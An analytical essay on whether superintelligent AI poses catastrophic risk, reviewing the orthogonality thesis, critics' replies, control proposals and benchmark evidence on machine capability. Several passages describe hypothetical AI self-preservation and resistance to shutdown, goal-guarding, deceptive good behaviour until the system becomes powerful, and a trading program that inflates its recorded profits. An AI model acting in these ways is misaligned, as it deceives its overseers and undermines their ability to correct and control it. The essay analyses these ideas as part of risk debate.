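A machine that is good at reaching its goals is a threat only if those goals lead to bad outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known defender of the idea that they might. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Häggström quotes, he defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people in almost every field they care about. But when he discusses goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end.

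The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence, in this narrower sense, could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Bostrom argues mainly that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A route planner, for example, uses the same method to find the fastest route to a hospital as to a bank that its user means to rob. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

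Bostrom thinks the thesis can survive the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what is right and then want to do it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argues, an agent might have other desires that outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at arranging his life to get what he wanted.

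These arguments show that a superintelligence with a strange goal is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring the second claim from the first and so exaggerating the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom adds that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but this is a separate claim about engineering. Experiments on what models pursue after training are relevant to that claim, but the orthogonality thesis could be true whatever the results.

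Bostrom also argues that a harmless-sounding goal could do harm, because agents with many different final goals would share instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their own thinking and acquiring resources. Even a machine that wanted only 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources after making them so that it could keep checking the count, provided the checks didn't use up anything it cared about. He makes an exception for agents that lack advanced technology or face rivals of similar strength, which may lose more than they gain by expanding, and his most frightening examples concern a machine that already has no serious rivals.

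### The point on which Wolfram and Bostrom agree

The orthogonality thesis separates a machine's ability from how human its goals are. So does Wolfram, who says that a box that thinks as well as a brain would have no human goals unless people supplied them. Wolfram could also accept Bostrom's point that Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the comedian, are close neighbours among all possible minds, and seem very different only because people judge by the narrow range of human minds.

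Wolfram infers from this that people will still have to choose the goals, and that computation without human purposes is not what people mean by intelligence. Bostrom instead infers that people can't rely on a very capable machine to care about them.

Bostrom and Wolfram both accept that ability doesn't bring human goals, but this premise supports Bostrom more than Wolfram. A machine could still have goals that people didn't mean to give it. A share-trading program whose owner tells it to maximise recorded profits may find a way to inflate the records. Its goal came from a person, as Wolfram says it must, but it isn't the one the person had in mind. The owner would still lose money even if we called the program unintelligent because it doesn't fit human purposes.

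### Müller and Cannon's objection

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticize Bostrom for using "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the risk argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (the whole range of human mental abilities and more) in the first and instrumental intelligence (skill at reaching a given goal) in the second. The argument is therefore invalid, because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

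Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, a machine that far exceeded people in every field should be able to reflect on its goals and change them for ethical reasons, as people sometimes do. The orthogonality thesis would then need new arguments. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be out of control. Programs that play Go already far exceed people at reaching their goal, but they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board.

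To become dangerous, a Go-playing program would have to think more widely. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Defenders of the risk argument expect it to have thoughts like these, but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts. Müller and Cannon say the line between these two kinds of thought "seems to be arbitrary".

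They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example supports the other side, because the general gives up an instrumental goal, winning the battle, for a further goal, winning the war, which stays the same throughout. A machine could reconsider its plans as freely without ever questioning their purpose.

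Häggström replies that the machine could think about ethics, but would have to judge any new goal by some standard. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal while it decides, so it picks whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is usually to keep its goal. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. The machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips.

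He also offers an explanation for the machine's supposed blindness to moral thoughts. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false. If it means more suffering, the machine can accept the claim and not care, just as a skilled swindler may understand perfectly well how much distress a fraud causes and not care.

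Häggström admits that his reply partly assumes what he wants to prove, since it takes for granted that a very intelligent machine can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if three disputed philosophical positions were all true in a strong enough form: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but gives it some probability, which reduces the risk without removing it. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom has pointed out that if the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

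Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle possibility, in which reflection might lead machines towards several possible goals, though far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. Developers would then have to make sure that a machine started out close enough to a good goal.

Häggström's reply refutes the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine can exceed people in every field, including ethical reasoning, without being moved by its conclusions, so "intelligence" can keep one meaning throughout the argument. Müller and Cannon have a stronger case when they doubt that every intelligent machine would have a fixed final goal, since people don't seem to have one. But a machine that revised its goals would not obviously be safer. Its reasoning might lead it to drop a good goal as well as a bad one, and its makers would find its behaviour harder to predict. Müller and Cannon accept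 that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Power instead of intelligence

The example of the village idiot's password suggests talking about power instead of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor propose this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe modern humans as already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

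Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, had made a similar distinction between intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while human techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person. A head of government and a hermit may have similar brains, but only the head of government can mobilise an army. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that machines would probably overtake human techne gradually, and that human organisations could control them. Presumably a machine would surpass the hermit long before it surpassed the government, so the government would have time to respond.

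This is a good reason to doubt that a clever program would become powerful as soon as somebody switched it on, but it is weaker evidence about how long gaining power would take. Human techne grew slowly because people had to invent it. A machine could read existing manuals, rent computers and pay specialists. Countries that industrialised late often did so much faster than Britain because they could copy what others had worked out.

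Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely. They describe the feared disaster in two steps, with more capability giving machines more power, and more power leading to a loss of human control. They say people who worry about superintelligence have given up on keeping very capable machines from gaining power, and so concentrate on giving the machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. Their methods include audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. For example, a company might let an AI prepare payments but require an employee to send them.

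They also argue that AI is not more intelligent than people who use AI, because using tools is part of human intelligence. They predict that machines won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting close to perfection. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human ability depends on data, training and tools as well as biology, so better AI also raises human ability.

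The chess comparison proves less about control than it seems to. A person with a chess program can always play as well as the program by copying its moves, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer. But the program then makes all the decisions. A machine's power counts as a person's power only while the machine does what the person wants, and the dispute is about whether it would.

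### Whether people could keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They give the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with important decisions.

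This argument works well against a machine that misunderstands its instructions from the start. Bostrom worries about a machine that behaves well while doing so serves its goal, and stops behaving well once it is powerful enough not to need human cooperation. Such a machine would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception, and safeguards outside the model would remain if those checks failed. How safe this approach is depends on whether tests on weaker systems in low-stakes settings show what stronger ones would do when the stakes are high.

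Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, but this gives little further protection. Organisations take years to adopt a new technology, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them, as the two acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They recommend making hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to damage. A machine acting against its owner's wishes wouldn't have to wait either, although the same defences would help against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

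The position on self-improvement has also changed. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that machines improving their own design would not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on a machine's power lie outside it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and names self-improvement as a possible cause. In a separate online note, he argues that people can stay in control without approving every task, as long as they oversee the process at enough points. He thinks this could fail if AI systems improved themselves in a loop with no people in it, and he suggests that regulators concentrate on such loops. This loop is very close to Good's intelligence explosion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change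 to set the pace, and treat goal alignment as one defence among many.

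## Do machine abilities rise together as computation grows?

The argument for catastrophic risk requires machines that outdo people at several tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. If these abilities rise together as developers use more computation, a single number can track how close machines are to that point. If they rise separately, a machine could be far ahead of people in one and far behind in another, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. Researchers now have evidence on this question from giving the same tests to thousands of AI models.

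### What more computation buys

Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Developers can increase it by buying faster chips, buying more chips, or finding algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles even if the chips perform the same number of operations as before.

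Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. Each year, the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down. Each figure is uncertain, so the total could be much higher or lower. If the trend lasted ten years, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

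The figure for algorithms comes partly from AlexNet, a program that set a record for recognising images in 2012. The number of operations needed to match its score has since fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching it five years later takes less than half a percent of the original operations. Because later models can do as well as earlier ones with far less computation, raw computation is a poor measure of ability.

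Some laws still use training computation as a stand-in for danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### Evidence for a common factor

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to score AI models. Suppose we score many models on ten benchmarks and look for the one number per model that best accounts for the differences in their scores. That number would explain 100% of the variance, a statistical measure of how much the scores differ, if all the scores rose and fell in perfect step, but only about 10% if the benchmarks were unrelated. Psychologists call such a number a general factor. In people, it typically explains 40–60% of the variance in a set of mental tests,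 according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Most studies find a stronger general factor in language models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In a group of models and benchmarks with complete scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variance. They also hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points out of 100. Using only five benchmarks, they could predict a model's other scores with a typical error of about four points.

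In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI found a weaker first factor, which explains about half the variance in benchmark scores. Models that score high on the second factor, which is only borderline significant, are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

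These shares aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, benchmarks and methods for handling missing scores. Even the number of factors varies, from three in an earlier study of 29 models to one in another study of 591. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as an example of what happens when researchers sample too narrow a range of tests and models.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on computation. The study covered more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The researchers compared several structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose very reliably with model size, and larger models generally take more computation to train. The separate factors were less uniform, and in some cases progress on one benchmark went with worse performance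 on another. Larger models therefore tend to be better overall, but a model can improve overall while getting worse at a particular kind of task.

### One index from many tests

Benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer separate the best models, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. If other models took both tests, their results show how much harder the second test is, so we can compare the old model with the new one.

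Their method gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single capability number for each model accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

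They also used the scale to estimate how much capability rises with computation. The models within each family of Meta's LLaMA models differ in size but share the same methods and data. Within these families, capability rose by a roughly constant amount, about 0.39 units, each time training computation grew tenfold. That is the difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini on their scale. Better algorithms added about 0.3 units a year with no extra computation, so reaching the same capability took about a sixth as much computation as it had a year earlier. This last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction in computation to a fifty-fold reduction.

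Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced seven more benchmarks for it. Its numbers are arbitrary; Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because in both the size of a step comes from the assumptions of a statistical model. This is a problem for claims about how fast capability is growing, but not for the claim that abilities rise together.

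Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is excellent in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

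The pluralists' objection about weights also applies to the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice as much without adding any information about the models. But the weights matter less here because the scores mostly rise together.

### Failures on easy questions

Models that can solve research problems in mathematics still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

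The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer each of the four variants in a group correctly four times in a row. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right only 72% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions.

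Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, and that their main problem is using it consistently. The paper's own figures are more mixed. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict standard came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which it may lack the ability to answer.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models often misjudged a position or direction in a picture, or miscounted objects. More computation at the time of answering did little to improve vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was free to reason for longer, its score on the strict standard rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

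The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its makers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would be right sixteen times in a row. On a single try, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than 91%.

Across a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, while models did the reverse. Among 19 narrower kinds of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The makers wrote all the candidates to make models fail, but that alone wouldn't explain why the order of difficulty for models is nearly the opposite of the order for people.

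Other tests also find that vision lags behind. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People who could see a record of their earlier moves scored 0.98 out of 1. With the same kind of record, GPT-5 scored only 0.63 in one version from images alone, but 0.99 when the images came with text that added no new information. For eight of the ten models, the conditions that people found hardest were not the hardest, and were sometimes among the easiest. Only 11 people took this test, and newer models may do better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90% on vision by the strict standard, against 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, so the gap is already fairly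 small in the best model.

### How both findings can be true

Test scores can have a strong common factor even when each model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 30, 40 and 50 on a vision test. Both scores rise by 10 points from each model to the next, so one number explains all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 40 points lower on vision than on mathematics. A factor study compares models with one another, so it can't detect a weakness that all of them share.

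A single number can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better without reliably showing how either compares with a person. If people scored 60 on both tests, all three models would beat them at mathematics and none would match them at vision, even though each new model was better than the last at both. This supports the pluralists' claim that no model is simply "at the human level".

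### Why a common factor need not be a single ability

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that is a statistical summary from one that is a cause. A school with the best orchestra in its region may also have the best football team and exam results, because it is rich enough to pay for all three. A general factor across schools would then measure wealth, and nobody would infer that music and football use the same skill.

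Time can produce a similar effect. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, and later AI models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models' release dates are further apart. Krakauer tested how much this matters using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. The general factor explained 90% of the variance before he removed the trend over time, and 77% afterwards. Most of the shared variance therefore can't be due to steady improvement over the years.

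Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a decline. He adds that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, but this is largely a matter of arithmetic. A model that beats its own average on some tests must fall below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation would have to be close to −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Two exceptions are more informative. Advanced mathematics and hard science questions still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming.

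Shared training data may explain much of what remains. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, which cover law, medicine, programming and much else. A model that learns more from this text will improve in all these subjects, even if each requires separate knowledge. Many models are also modified copies of others, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so a study of 4,000 models has far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

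The common factor may also partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected come from tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and the use of software tools, which are skills that developers want to sell and researchers can easily grade. The factor might have been much weaker if the tests had included comforting a friend, judging a wine or finding a way through a forest.

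Finally, abilities may rise together because developers work on many of them at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claude's benchmark results as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

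The LLaMA results point somewhat the other way. Within each family, Meta used the same methods and data, so separate work on each ability can't explain why the models' overall capability rose with computation. But this doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability, because a larger model might learn many separate skills better from the same text.

### What would settle it

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. If models with a higher index also did better on many such tasks, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the link between the index and performance on unusual tasks look weaker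 than it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' combined scores on three psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one part of the tests, a set of visual puzzles about finding the missing figure in a grid, had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). Neither figure is reliable, because the study compared at most ten models, and the puzzles may have depended more on visual perception than on reasoning.

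A controlled experiment would be stronger evidence. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one a lot of extra training in programming alone, and test both on tasks with no obvious connection to programming, such as negotiation or reading maps. If the extra training improved nearly everything, and training in other single fields did the same, that would be good reason to believe in one underlying ability. If it improved only programming and closely related skills, the common factor would mostly reflect developers' decisions to improve everything at once.

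Machines could go on to surpass people whether their abilities rise together because they share a deep cause or only because developers work on many of them at once. Even if developers' choices are the reason, Epoch AI expects abilities to keep rising across the board for as long as developers can pay for the data and computation. But abilities that nobody paid for would then lag behind, and a model would become dangerously persuasive mainly if someone trained it to persuade. If abilities share a deep cause, a developer who only wanted a model to program better could also make it better at manipulating people.

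## How far above human performance is there room to go?

People already do some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, as well as anything could. Other tasks, such as predicting a fair roulette wheel, are so hard that the best possible mind would do no better than a beginner. How far machines can surpass people depends on how much intellectual work is like either of these kinds of task.

### People as universal explainers

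The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no kind of understanding is beyond people. He makes the case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, people can use computers to make up for it, as they have long used pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no extra computation could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable to people, and Deutsch thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

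In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers whether love or mathematical insight might need special hardware that only some minds have. He argues that any such part of a brain would affect the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and levels could replace it. He concludes that people and artificial general intelligences have the same range of possible thoughts, and that hardware can make them differ only in speed and memory. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes required.

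The argument's weakest step is from computing to explaining. A universal computer can run any program someone gives it, but Einstein had to find the theory of relativity himself. A brain that could in principle hold every good theory might still never come up with some of them.

Extra memory may also change what a person can understand. A contributor to the forum discussion says he could have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of advanced physics without any idea of what they were for. Similarly, an adult with a pencil might carry out a vast calculation without understanding it. If that adult's brain gradually gained enough memory to make sense of the whole calculation, people with ordinary brains still wouldn't understand it.

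Even if Deutsch is right, his claim allows very large differences in performance. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, because they lack knowledge and culture rather than hardware. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. On this view, a person who struggles with a deposit slip has the same range as a pioneer of quantum computing. A machine could be as far ahead of the pioneer as the pioneer is ahead of that person and still have the same range as both.

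### Processes that nobody can predict

Chaos sets a firmer limit, because small errors in measuring a chaotic system's starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of measurements would then make forecasts useful for only about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Detailed weather forecasts currently become less accurate than predicting the historical average after about ten days, and no amount of intelligence could extend them by a year without impossibly precise measurements.

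Computational irreducibility is less of an obstacle than chaos, because a fast enough machine that knew the exact rule and starting state could still run the process ahead of time. Chaos limits weather forecasts because nobody knows the exact starting state of the atmosphere.

But achieving a goal doesn't always require long-range prediction. A good pinball player can't foresee where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. A roof keeps people dry without anyone predicting when it will rain. Chaos does prevent an agent from setting a distant event in motion and then leaving it alone, because unpredictable errors build up unless the agent keeps correcting them. If human brains are chaotic, a machine trying to manipulate someone over several months would have to keep watching and adjusting. That would make the task harder, but it wouldn't reduce the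 machine's ability to the human level.

### What machines can have more of

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They list several advantages of digital systems that increase with computing power. Models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster computers let them think faster. Their working memory can be far larger than a person's. They can move to better hardware, and groups of them can share what each has learned. Developers can also copy a trained system along with everything it remembers. A machine that had learned surgery once could therefore perform it in a thousand hospitals, whereas a human surgeon's skill takes many years to acquire and is lost when the surgeon dies.

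Running copies of an AI system could become extremely cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if AI never improved, people could afford to use far more of it.

They also list limits that apply to any intelligence, however advanced:

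- Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and a finite space can hold only a finite amount of information.
- Some experiments take a fixed time, and building things takes time, energy and materials.
- Measurements have finite precision, and some facts are impossible to observe.
- Some problems take too long for any computer, and others have no general method of solution at all.

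Some of these limits are far above human performance. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most, while light travels three million times as fast. Other limits, such as the time a seed takes to grow, already constrain people however intelligent they are, and would constrain machines almost as much. Computer scientists usually prove limits for the worst cases of a problem, but approximate answers to ordinary cases are often much easier to find. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

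### Games

Games give the clearest evidence, because the winner is obvious and the rules fix what perfect play can achieve. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2,882 Elo, and the best programs are rated around 3,600. These ratings come from separate groups of opponents, so the comparison is rough, but a rating gap of 700 means the stronger side should score about 98% of the available points.

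Human champions also played Go far below the best possible level. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Nineteen months later, DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to nil. These results would not have been possible if Lee's play had been close to perfect.

Programs improved largely because they became better at judging which moves were worth examining, not through more computation alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails at almost everything except toy problems, and even at chess. The number of possible continuations grows too fast.

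Perfect play still limits how well a machine can do in a game. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no future machine can beat a program that plays it perfectly. Nobody has found such a proof for chess, but the best programs draw so many games from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from unbalanced openings.

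Elo ratings in chess show how quickly the room for improvement can shrink. Suppose a program drew one game in a hundred against a perfect player and lost the rest. The perfect player would score 99.5% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 920 Elo points. A program that drew half its games and lost the rest would be only about 190 points behind. Ratings therefore can't keep rising forever, even if computers keep improving.

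Superhuman programs can also have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered. KataGo was much better than any person at ordinary Go, but it still had considerable room to improve.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has no fixed score that marks the best anyone could do. A forecaster who is right every time may just have had easy questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. The usual method is therefore to compare forecasters on the same questions.

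The forecasting website Metaculus does this with a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The questions concern events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the following leads for the professionals:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
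| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The lead in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the two teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

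Noise could limit these scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and no available information could improve on that figure, so the best possible forecast is 70%. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On average, a forecast of 40% would score about 18 points less than the ideal forecast, while a forecast of 65% would score only about half a point less. Two forecasters who are both close to the ideal will therefore get almost the same score, even if one is much more intelligent.

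The professionals may be close to that limit on short-term questions. On another test, ForecastBench, forecasters can see prediction market prices, which reflect the bets of many people. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters with the prices they saw. Of these, 442 did worse than the prices, and none demonstrably did better. This suggests that thinking harder about the same public information would help little. Finding new information could still help, and a small advantage would be hard to detect.

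On the other hand, the bots were 20 points behind only a year earlier, and two close seasons can't show that they have stopped improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of prediction. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

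Longer-term questions may leave more or less room for skill than short-term ones. Chaos makes distant events harder to predict, but predicting them also depends more on understanding causes and less on following the news. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that provides human forecasts to clients, argues that short-term questions limit what these contests can show. The firm adds that language models haven't matched its superforecasters in a small sample of its own work.

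If the bots pull well ahead of the professionals over the next few seasons, their current near-parity will have been temporary. If quite different systems all level off at about the same score while their computation keeps growing, noise will be the better explanation. Both explanations fit the evidence so far, though the market comparison makes a low ceiling slightly more likely on short-term questions about public events.

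### Mathematics

Mathematics has no such noise because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can check any proof written in a suitable formal language. An open problem is one that nobody has solved, so a machine that solves one has exceeded the best human performance so far.

In June 2026 machines still seemed to be behind humans at research mathematics. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of research problems. The project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so models can't find the answers online (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). But a test of problems people have already solved can't measure how far a machine is ahead of them.

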